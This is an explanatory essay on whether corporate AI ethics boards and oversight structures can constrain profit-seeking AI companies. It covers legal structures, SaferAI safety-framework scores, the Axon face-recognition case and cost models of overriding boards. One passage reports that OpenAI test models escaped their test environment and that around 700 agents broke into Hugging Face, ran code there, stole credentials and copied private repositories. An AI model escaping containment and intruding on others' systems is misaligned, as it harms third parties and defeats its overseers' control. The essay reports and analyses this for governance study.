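# Procedural and substantive approaches to AI governance: can ethics boards and diversity requirements constrain profit-seeking firms?

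## What corporate AI ethics boards are and who they answer to

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up, or pays others to set up, to review the ethics of its AI products or decisions. Some boards consist of outside experts who meet a few times a year, and others consist of employees. A few have legal powers over the company. They may be called councils, committees or trusts, among other names, but the name doesn't reliably indicate how much power a board has. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines the term broadly enough to cover all of these, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior".

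Corporate AI ethics boards in the United States are mostly voluntary. Federal rules require biomedical researchers to submit clinical trials to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study protects its subjects, but do not require companies to have an AI ethics board. Companies are therefore, as TechTarget puts it, essentially self-regulated. A company that has a board has usually chosen its first members and decided its powers.

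### The chain of command in a company

The board of directors, unlike an ethics board, legally governs a company. Shareholders elect the directors, who choose, and can dismiss, the chief executive. The chief executive hires managers, who decide what the company builds, how it tests its products and when it starts selling them.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter more than those of any other state. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", and shareholders have no right to manage it day to day. The common belief that shareholders own and run the business is wrong, according to Open Casebook, a set of teaching materials for law students. A shareholder who believes that a chatbot is dangerous cannot order the company to withdraw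 it, but she can vote for other directors who might.

Directors have wide freedom to make business decisions, but according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, they owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noted in explaining its own governance that shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when shareholders do. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may put customers or the public ahead of shareholders, but these arrangements all favor shareholders, and no other group has comparable power over directors.

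A company can loosen this arrangement in two ways. It can become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's business arm. This form gives directors legal room to turn down a profitable but harmful product, though it does not give the people the product would harm a vote on who the directors are. A company can also rewrite its charter (formally, its certificate of incorporation). Section 141(a) applies "except as may be otherwise provided" in the charter or elsewhere in the statute, and a charter can give some of the directors' powers to other people or create shares with special voting rights.

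### External harm

The usual reason for loosening it is external harm, meaning harm to others that the company does not pay for. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. Anthropic adds the risk that a failing bank passes on to the whole financial system. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain for a lower price, a higher wage or better terms. The general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with.

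In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that around 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI had decided how to run the tests and how closely to monitor them without Hugging Face's agreement, but Hugging Face will bear the cost of its clean-up unless a settlement or a court makes OpenAI pay.

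Suppose a company expects a profit *p* from releasing a product that will do outsiders harm *h*, which the company will never pay for. A company that considers only profit releases the product whenever *p* is greater than zero. If harm to outsiders also counts, release is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *h* (ignoring, for simplicity, any benefits to customers and bystanders). With a profit of $10 million and an external harm of $30 million, shareholders gain $10 million but society as a whole loses $20 million. Private profit and the public interest therefore conflict only when *p* is between zero and *h*. An ethics board has no reason to stop a release when *p* is greater than *h*, and a self-interested company would cancel the release anyway when *p* is below zero.

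People disagree about how often profit and the public interest conflict at AI companies. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success align in most of its day-to-day decisions and conflict in rare, extreme events. It has an obvious interest in believing this, although it also expects AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size. Critics see the conflict everywhere. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes both companies as captured by market incentives and protecting "future investor value rather than the public interest".

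Can an ethics board, or a rule about who must sit on a board, make a profit-seeking company give up something it wants for the sake of people outside the company? If a board succeeds, is that because of who sits on it and how they deliberate, or because of the power it holds?

### Five places to attach a board

An ethics board's influence depends largely on where it sits in the company's chain of command. It is weakest outside that chain, as an external advisory council. IMD, a Swiss business school, says that a company typically appoints such a council for its members' expertise in AI or data, draws most of them from outside the company, and asks them for feedback on its plans. The company can legally ignore their recommendations. Google had an eight-member council of this type, which it shut down a week after announcing it.

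An internal review committee operates lower in the company, at management level. Its members are employees who review projects alongside or as part of their ordinary work. Microsoft's Aether committee, which had 20 members when Schuett and colleagues compared boards in 2023, advised the company's leadership in this way. Employees know the products and can easily ask engineers about test results, but they also work for the people whose plans they review.

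A company can give an outside group binding powers by signing a contract to carry out the group's decisions. The standard example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on whether a post stays up on Facebook or Instagram.

The remaining two kinds are at the top of the chain of authority. The first is a committee of directors, a small group within a board that oversees one subject, as audit committees have long overseen accounts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, is an example, although it is a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, not of the company's own board. The second is a trust or foundation that appoints directors. It is above the board and holds a power that normally belongs to shareholders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026,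 *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The trust does not itself approve or reject products. It can replace directors, who can replace a chief executive, who can stop a release, but this process is slow when the release is a week away.

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has "ethics" in its name, and calling them ethics boards stretches the term, but they belong in the comparison because they do the same job with more power. One company can also have several kinds of oversight body at once. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee of directors sits above both and can intervene. A foundation oversees the whole company and appoints and removes its directors.

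| Kind of body | Who appoints its members | Who pays them | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External advisory council | The company | The company, if anyone does | The company |
| Internal review committee | Management | The company, through their salaries | Management or the directors |
| External body with binding powers | At Meta, trustees whom Meta chose; a committee of sitting members proposes newcomers | At Meta, a trust that Meta funds | Depends on the contract; the company can decline to renew the money |
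| Committee of directors | The board of directors, from among its own members | The company or its parent body | The board of directors, unless an outside agreement forbids it |
| Trust or foundation that appoints directors | At Anthropic, the company's directors at first, then the sitting trustees | Varies; Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company | At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of shareholders |

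As the right-hand column shows, the company under review in the first two rows can end the review whenever it likes. This is harder in the lower rows, but even a trust that picks most of the directors answers to someone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the company's trust. Anthropic describes its shareholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent as a failsafe for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. Outsiders could not check the details in early October 2026 because the trust agreement was not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

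### Five design questions

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote the first detailed guide to the choices a company faces when it sets up an AI ethics board. They focused on accidents and misuse that could harm large groups of people, and examined how each choice would affect a board's ability to reduce those risks. They grouped the choices into five areas: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

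Responsibilities come first because a board can do very different jobs. It might advise the directors on strategy, review a model before release, help to assess risks, check the company's overall risk management, interpret its published principles, or serve as a safe contact for whistleblowers. These jobs need different people and different amounts of time. A group that meets twice a year can hardly examine every model before launch, though it can comment on a research agenda. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on the board's assessments.

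The main choice in an ethics board's legal structure is whether to place it inside or outside the company. An internal board gets information easily, but senior management can disband it, and its members have little protection when they argue against a profitable plan. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract, but it learns about the company more slowly, and much of what it learns comes from the company itself.

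Membership rules cover how people join and leave the board, how many there are, their expertise and their pay. The boards in the 2023 comparison ranged from seven or eight members to 22. Pay ran from a few thousand dollars a year plus a fee for each meeting at Axon, which makes police equipment, to a reported six-figure salary at Meta's Oversight Board. A company that can dismiss members for their decisions can get the decisions it wants, so Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct.

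A board's decision-making rules can determine outcomes. If the quorum (the number of members who must be present for a valid vote) is too high, the board will often be unable to act. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board may not meet during an emergency. A company that pays a board directly can also hint that the money might stop, which is one argument for Meta's practice of funding a trust several years ahead. Access to information is harder to secure, since a company can grant every request and still bury the important page in a long document.

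The most consequential choice in designing an ethics board is whether the company must follow its decisions. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could name only one ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board. They added that even a binding contract has limits, because a company that breaks it faces at worst liability for the breach, and the board cannot force it to comply. A board can still speak out publicly or resign, and employees can threaten to leave, but this pressure works only if the company cares about it. Rights attached to shares or written into a charter are usually stronger. For example, if a trust holds the shares that elect a director, its vote puts that director in office without the company having to agree.

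That picture is now out of date. The version of the paper that a journal published in 2024 dropped the sentence about Meta and added Anthropic's trust. Then, in October 2025, OpenAI committed to keeping its safety committee with the nonprofit and giving the committee authority to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This goes further than Meta's commitment, which covers individual posts, because it covers whether a product is released at all. Schuett and colleagues had expected many companies to resist such a powerful board because it would reduce their own power. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured OpenAI's commitment as a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

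## Judging a board by its procedures or by its effects

On paper, the safety committee that OpenAI promised to Delaware's attorney general has more power than almost any earlier ethics board. One way to judge the committee is to read the documents and check who sits on it, what information it receives and what it can order. The other is to wait until it objects to something OpenAI badly wants to release, and see what OpenAI does.

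A procedural standard assesses who decides and how, including membership, independence, consultation, records and reasons. A substantive standard assesses what the company decided and what followed from it. A rule is procedural if two companies that follow identical steps but reach opposite decisions both comply. It is substantive if two companies that sell the same product either both comply or both break it, even when one reviewed the product for months and the other sold it on the chief executive's whim.

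A requirement to consult the board is procedural. A company meets it by sending the board a paper and listening to its objections, and can then launch the product anyway. A ban on face recognition in body cameras is substantive, so a company complies if its cameras lack the feature, even if nobody there discussed the ethics.

The rule "The board may veto a launch" is harder to classify. It is procedural in form because it specifies who decides but not what they decide, so the board may approve every launch or none. But a veto stops the launch, which consultation alone cannot do. Whether the veto has any effect in practice depends on what the members know and whether they hear of a launch in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions at AI companies, describes a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

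Many rules combine a procedure with a substantive limit. The rule "No launch until an outside laboratory has measured an error rate below 1% for every ethnic group" contains a procedure (the outside laboratory) and a limit (the 1%). A company could break only the procedure by launching after its own engineers measured 0.5%, or only the limit by launching after the laboratory measured 3%.

### When a fair procedure is enough

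The substantive standard is needed because a good procedure does not always guarantee a good result. In *A Theory of Justice*, the best-known modern work on what makes a society just, Rawls (1999) explained when it does by distinguishing perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is a cake. Several people want equal slices, so one of them cuts and takes the last piece. The cutter can only be sure of a large slice by making all the slices equal. Equal shares are the right result by a standard that does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce them. Rawls assumed that the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as possible, and he thought such cases rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest. The procedure works because the cutter gets the smallest slice if the slices are unequal. A company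 whose product causes external harm is in the opposite position, because it makes the decisions and takes the profit while the harm falls on people who have no say.

A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. We know the right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he did it, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that. Most ethics review is like this. In the simplified case from the previous section, a release is worthwhile when the profit *p* is greater than the external harm *h*, whatever a board believes. Suppose a company proposes 100 releases, of which 20 would do more harm than good. A board that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones will stop 16 bad releases, let four through and block four worthwhile ones. More independent members or better information should reduce these errors but will not eliminate them.

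Pure procedural justice applies when there is no independent standard for the right result. If players freely join a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. The same holds when a company draws five board members by lot from a pool of equally qualified volunteers, since no group of five is the correct one. Some questions of value may come close. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about how rudely a chatbot may joke about religion, and a fair vote may be the best available way to decide.

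*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that good outcomes justify the procedure in the cases of the cake and the trial, while in a lottery the procedure justifies the outcome. A company that offers "our ethics board approved it" as the last word is treating the board's review like a lottery, as if approval alone made the result fair. That is a mistake wherever outsiders may get hurt, because their injuries are a standard for judging the result independently of the procedure. Rawls also held that a fair procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out, so a company that skipped the review cannot defend itself by saying that its board would have approved.

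Good procedures can still have some value in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, most philosophers judge a procedure largely by the results it tends to produce, but a procedure can also treat people well or badly, for instance by giving them a proper chance to state their case. Social psychologists have found that people often care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about the outcome. An ethics board therefore gives something of value to the people it hears, even if it rules against them, but not to people it never hears.

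### Scoring what companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is a large procedural check of 12 AI companies' safety policies, carried out for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, explain how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and weighted the results. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

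Several criteria concern oversight bodies of the kinds this comparison covers.

| The framework provides for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 10% | Meta and Naver 25% |
| A committee of directors that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | Naver 90%; nine companies 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board of directors | 0% | 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; the rest 0% |
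| People who can challenge management's decisions | 50% | 25% | G42 and NVIDIA 50%; seven companies 10% or less |
| Outside audit or review | 50% | 75% | G42 90% |

OpenAI's 90% in the top row is for its Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations OpenAI's leaders can reject. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down for this on a separate criterion, challenging management, because its leaders can decide without the group. But a reader who saw only the 90% might think the group was powerful. Anthropic earned its 75% for outside review by promising roughly annual checks by a third party, but its policy limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had taken every required step without assessing whether the model was safe.

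These scores are useful as measures of what companies promise. Anyone can read the frameworks, compare one company's promises with another's, and notice when a later version drops something. A low score on oversight is stronger evidence than a high one, because a board that receives no reports and has no powers can hardly constrain anybody, while a board with excellent paperwork may still fail to. Even a low score is not conclusive, since a company may do more in private than it promises in public.

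Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They graded documents and did not observe what companies did. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers also graded whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold even if it was so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that scored well on governance. Anthropic's marks are for a May 2025 policy that it replaced in February 2026.

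A company that copied the best existing promise on every governance criterion would score 75% on governance. Doing the same for risk analysis, which includes stating how much risk is too much, would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. A less charitable explanation is that a committee is easier to promise than a limit on risk. The typical company had promised little in either area, with median scores of 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis.

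### What would the company have done anyway?

To apply the substantive standard, an evaluator has to know what the company would have done without the board. The board constrained the company if it changed what the company did and the company would have preferred not to change. A board that spots a fault in time to save the company an expensive recall has given good advice, but it has not constrained the company, because the company is glad of the change.

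Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the board. The best evidence is usually a plan or budget that the company wrote before the board met. Failing that, an evaluator can look at how the company behaved before it had a board, or at what similar companies did without one. All of this evidence can mislead, and it tends to make the board look more effective than it was.

Axon, the police equipment company, is a good test case. In 2019 its ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon shelved it. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story from December 2025, says that the board led the company to abandon the technology temporarily. There are four ways a case like this can look like constraint without being it.

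The advice may have suited Axon anyway. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, cited both ethical concerns and "technological limitations" in 2019. Face recognition worked less well on live video than on posed photographs, and a camera that picks out the wrong person is both dangerous and a bad product. But Smith wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that police agencies had wanted the feature, so Axon probably gave up some sales. He has an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice, and only Axon's product plans from before the report would show how much the company gave up.

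A company that controls its board's agenda can also refer only the easy cases. Suppose it launches 30 products in a year, sends the board the 27 that nobody minds and withholds the three that worry its own engineers. It can then follow every recommendation without giving up anything. This explanation does not fit Axon in 2019, because face recognition was about as hard a question as the company faced.

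Other pressures may also have influenced Axon. In April 2018 the American privacy group EPIC joined a coalition of civil rights organisations in urging Axon's board to keep real-time face recognition off body cameras (EPIC 2018). According to the Associated Press story, a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped to push Axon and larger technology companies to pause sales of such software to police. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it has also held back from using face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively, and Axon's board had no authority over Motorola. So the board can't take all the credit. But the campaigners addressed their letter to the board, and it may have given them access to the company that they would otherwise have lacked.

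Finally, the company may later reverse a decision to delay. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon cameras that checked faces against a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as risky and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Smith says that the trial is research, not a product launch, and that the 2019 decision only ever meant "not yet". Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, wants Axon to publish its evidence that the technology has improved enough. Axon would not name the supplier of its face recognition software, but Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* did so the following April.

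A six-year delay is still an effect if Axon would otherwise have gone ahead in 2019. An evaluator should note how long the delay lasted and whether the original reason for it had gone away, which people dispute in this case. Smith says the technology is now significantly more accurate, while Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect it, and can do so disproportionately for people with darker skin.

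### Fifty recommendations

A company's published figures can be a poor guide to its ethics board's effect. If a hypothetical board makes 50 recommendations in a year and the company follows 45, the company can truthfully announce that it accepted 90% of the board's advice.

| The company's response | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Followed, and had planned to do it already | 42 |
| Followed, and changed its plans | 3 |
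| Refused; each would have cancelled a product | 5 |

The board changed three of 50 decisions, or 6%. It disagreed with the company's plans only eight times, and won three of those disagreements. It recommended cancelling a product five times, but the company did not follow any of those recommendations.

Suppose the three changes cost the company $200,000 each, and it expected to earn $20 million from each of the five products. The board then asked the company to give up $100.6 million in all, and the company gave up $0.6 million, or about 0.6%. Suppose a second board made ten recommendations and its company followed only four, two of which cancelled products expected to earn $20 million each. The second board would have a far lower acceptance rate but would have constrained its company far more.

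The company may still have been right to refuse. If the profit from those five products was greater than the harm to outsiders, cancelling them would have been a mistake. A $200,000 change, meanwhile, might have prevented a death. Constraint measures only what a company gave up, so a full substantive assessment also has to establish whether giving it up did any good.

To get from the 90% to the 6%, someone needs records that the company made at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision register that comes close to this. For every consequential decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would record all of this before acting and add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.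 The supervisor would not disclose the names of people who objected, so that junior employees could object without being punished for it.

The company would also publish how many decisions it recorded and how many were challenged, changed after a challenge, or stopped. For the invented company, these counts would be 50, eight, three and zero. Rosenbacke and colleagues put most weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. They are wary of counting stops, because frequent stops may mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that the work is careless. A count of zero is ambiguous too. If engineers drop their worst ideas because they expect the board to refuse them, the board is constraining the company but the figures don't show it. A good register would therefore include earlier choices, such as which tests to run, because hundreds of these may make a release almost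 inevitable before anyone decides on it.

For the counterfactual test, the register's proposed entries would also need to include what the company planned to do before anyone objected and how much money was at stake. Without the original plan, nobody can tell the 42 recommendations from the three. The company would also have to record which decisions it never sent to the board, so that readers could detect a habit of referring only easy cases.

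The timing of an objection matters as much as its content. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if employees write up an objection after the decision, the record shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed the decision. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. They also acknowledge that the theories behind their proposals do not establish that the proposals will work.

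### The argument against "procedural fetishism"

A register is also a procedure, and a company could keep one carefully while changing nothing. In their chapter *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) argue that procedures are commonly used this way, often deliberately. Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, has also made this argument elsewhere. She uses "procedural fetishism" to mean excessive faith that safeguards such as transparency and due process can restrain powerful companies and governments. Bednarz and Zalnieriute accept that procedures help make automated decisions accurate and consistent, but they object to relying on procedures alone.

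The argument starts from the premise that procedures look neutral. People who disagree about whether the police should scan faces in the street may well agree that someone should carry out an impact assessment first. Politicians, judges and companies can then appear to act without prohibiting anything. Some procedures, such as a requirement to consult the board, plainly work this way.

The next premise is that procedures confer legitimacy regardless of their outcomes. Bednarz and Zalnieriute reach a darker conclusion from the same psychological research that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show that fair treatment matters to people. If people judge an institution largely by how it reaches decisions, a company can win their trust by improving its process without changing its policies. Bednarz and Zalnieriute think Facebook's Oversight Board was designed mainly for this purpose.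 The research supports the claim that this could work, but it cannot show what Facebook intended.

A third premise is that companies regulate themselves only when doing so is profitable. On this view, they disclose and correct what is commercially convenient, and use voluntary bodies to head off binding laws, a practice critics often call ethics washing. Bednarz and Zalnieriute's examples include Google's refusal to explain how it had selected a controversial member of its short-lived advisory council. The examples are telling but few, and Bednarz and Zalnieriute chose them to make the point. Even if the premise is true, a board may still constrain a company, because a company that sets up a board for its reputation may later find that ignoring the board would damage that reputation.

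The last premise is that governments accept the appearance of compliance. Once a law requires safeguards, lawyers and compliance staff turn it into checklists, training courses and job titles, and officials come to treat these as proof that the company is obeying the law. The chapter's broadest evidence for this is a set of 26 recent studies of European and American privacy laws. According to the chapter, none of them found that the laws had meaningfully influenced the protection of people's privacy. Privacy compliance differs from ethics review but produces the same kind of committees and forms.

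Bednarz and Zalnieriute conclude that adding procedures mostly protects the existing distribution of power. They argue that reformers should instead seek substantive changes: a binding treaty that limits what companies may do with personal data, bans on some technologies, higher taxes, the break-up of the largest companies and public control of essential services.

The main question is whether procedures displace substantive limits. The chapter shows that companies want this to happen, but not that it usually does. Face recognition is a counterexample, since several American states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict police use of it despite the existence of Axon's ethics board.

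Defenders of procedures can reply that people disagree about what the right outcome is, as Bednarz and Zalnieriute acknowledge. The European Union bans police from scanning faces in public in real time, except in cases of serious crime. Police in London have used the technology for a decade, and British forces have made 1,300 arrests with it in two years. When reasonable people differ this much, they may be able to agree only on who should decide. Part of Friedman's complaint about the Edmonton trial was that neither the police nor a supplier should make such a decision alone. But this reply supports parliaments more than corporate ethics boards. Rawls held that a procedure can make its results fair only if the background conditions are fair, and a panel whose members the company picked is not a fair way for citizens to settle a disagreement with that company. People also agree that some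 outcomes are wrong, such as test models breaking into another company's servers.

Another reply is that outcomes appear late and depend on luck. A decision to release a model may look wise for three years and terrible in the fourth, but someone has to judge the board before then. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the people involved disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, given what they knew at the time. They warn that if reviewers look only at results, a surgeon can protect his record by turning away the patients most likely to die. These are good reasons to be cautious about judging a board by its distant effects. They are weaker reasons not to judge it by the company's decisions, because an evaluator can see within days whether the company cancelled a product.

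The most serious reply is that people can check procedures before any harm occurs. Aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI, such as a biological weapon built with its help, could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn from the first mistake. A standard that evaluators can apply only after a disaster is no use in such cases. This is a strong argument for checks in advance, but a company can also commit to substantive limits in advance. It could promise, for instance, not to release a model if more than 1% of attempts to get round its safeguards succeed. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies on whether they had set measurable thresholds of this kind for their safeguards against misuse, and none scored more than 10%.

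## Why a profit-seeking firm would follow or ignore an ethics board

A company that promises in advance to limit its risks can also drop the promise when it becomes expensive. According to Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, OpenAI insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. Abiri thinks that corporate ethics generally "persist until they become inconvenient". Applied to ethics boards, the sceptical argument runs like this:

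1. A profit-seeking firm acts for profit.
2. The firm appoints, informs and pays its ethics board, and can dissolve it.
3. The firm therefore keeps a constraint only while obeying it costs less than ignoring or removing it.
4. So the board gives way when the stakes are highest.

Under this argument, a company may still often follow its board's recommendations. The hypothetical company that followed 45 of its board's 50 recommendations is consistent with the argument, because it refused only the five that would have cancelled a product. But if the argument is right, no board can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

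### What it costs to overrule a board

A simple model illustrates the comparison of costs. Let *g* be the company's expected gain from going ahead with a project that the board opposes, minus the cost of any harm that the company itself will pay for. Let *c* be the cost of ignoring an advisory objection, in bad publicity, resignations, and lost staff or customers. Let *k* be the cost of bypassing or abolishing a veto, which might add legal fees and a fight with regulators. A company that cares only about money takes advice to cancel a project only if *g* is at most *c*, and respects a veto only if *g* is at most *k*.

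Suppose a product would earn $100 million and do $400 million of harm, of which the company expects to pay 10%. Then *g* is $100 million minus $40 million, or $60 million, although the release would leave society as a whole $300 million worse off. If *c*, the cost of ignoring the board's advice, is $20 million, the company still gains $40 million by ignoring it. If the board has a veto and *k*, the cost of bypassing it, is $80 million, the company would lose $20 million by releasing the product, so it complies. If the product would instead earn $240 million and do the same harm, *g* rises to $200 million and the company bypasses the veto too.

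| Profit | *g* | The board can only advise (*c* = $20m) | The board has a veto (*k* = $80m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $10m | The company cancels | The company cancels |
| $100m | $60m | It goes ahead and is $40m better off | The company cancels |
| $240m | $200m | It goes ahead and is $180m better off | It bypasses the veto and is $120m better off |

Axon's ethics board and OpenAI's well-being council, which advises on users' mental health, can rely only on *c*. Public benefit corporations and trusts that appoint directors are ways to raise *k*. Legal liability lowers *g*. If the company had to pay for 20% of the harm instead of 10%, *g* on the $100 million product would fall to $20 million, and advice would be just enough to stop it.

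In this model, harm to outsiders affects the company's decision only through the part that the company pays for. A product with a profit of $65 million and a harm of $50 million also has a *g* of $60 million, so the same veto stops it, even though releasing it would do more good than harm. Making a veto expensive to bypass therefore leads the company to follow the board's mistaken vetoes as well as its good ones.

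In the model, the sceptical conclusion that boards lose when the stakes are highest holds only if *c* and *k* grow more slowly than *g*. If bypassing the veto on the $240 million product would cost $220 million, because a bigger launch attracts more reporters and lawsuits, the veto holds. Publicity probably grows with the size of a launch, but there is no particular reason to expect it to keep pace with the profit.

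### Does a company want only profit?

Some people in a company want things other than money. If a founder who controls the votes would give up $50 million to avoid being responsible for the harm, the company will act as though *g* were $10 million, and advice will be enough.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why such motives tend to weaken. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". A bidder might offer shareholders a high price for a clean company, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier themselves to avoid a takeover. Hart and Zingales add that directors often mistakenly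 believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limited their investors' power, partly to prevent this. According to the chapter, they left themselves open to pressure from employees and suppliers who hold a share of future profits. When the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff got him reinstated. In the model, a firm risks losing staff if it ignores its board, but OpenAI faced that risk if it obeyed.

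It is hard to know how much of that was about money. Employees may have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. Staff also differed among themselves, and several of the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose instead to change companies' goals by converting the main AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership. They cite research suggesting that companies with such features respond better to people's needs and to environmental problems. However, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and went on to raise billions of dollars from investors, so a laboratory that needs very expensive computers may come under commercial pressure whatever its legal form.

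### Formal and real authority

A company may not be in control even if it can dissolve its ethics board whenever it likes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose results neither of them knows. Each can put effort into finding out. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, because she might choose something worse on her own. He then has real authority, although she could legally overrule him. She defers to him only if their aims overlap enough for her to gain from his favourite project.

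Directors can be in the superior's position. If they know little about how a chatbot affects teenagers, they may do what a panel of psychologists recommends, even though the panel has no formal power. The company's right to ignore its advisers matters less when the advisers know much more than it does and want roughly the same things.

An ethics board with a veto can also be the ignorant superior. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 proposed releases would do more harm than good. A board with time to examine only 25 random releases would see about five of the bad ones. If it approves the other 75 unseen, about 15 bad releases go through. If it refuses them all, it blocks about 60 good ones, so even a conscientious board might approve the releases it hasn't examined. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both increase rubber-stamping. A company can therefore weaken a veto without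 removing it by sending the board more cases and sending them later.

They also described contingent delegation, which closely resembles the comparison of *g* and *k*. The superior hands over a decision but can take it back at a high cost, as when a legislature impeaches a president or shareholders replace a management team through a takeover. She intervenes only when leaving the decision alone would cost her more than taking it back.

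A superior may still have selfish reasons to give up power permanently. In the model, a subordinate works harder to find out which project is best when he knows that nobody can overrule him. Similarly, an ethics board has more reason to read a 300-page test report if its decisions are binding than if the firm will probably ignore its advice.

The drawback of a powerful board is that other people may tell it less. Suppose a product team has a 60% chance of identifying its favourite project itself, and expects to keep 30% of that project's benefit if the board chooses instead. Under Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, the team would tell the board nothing that would help it investigate, because 30% is less than 60%. The team would help if it expected to keep 80%.

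Something similar can happen to a whole company. Anthropic's safety policy used to require costly new safeguards, or a pause, once a model became capable enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that one of the company's reasons for changing the policy was that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had become that capable.

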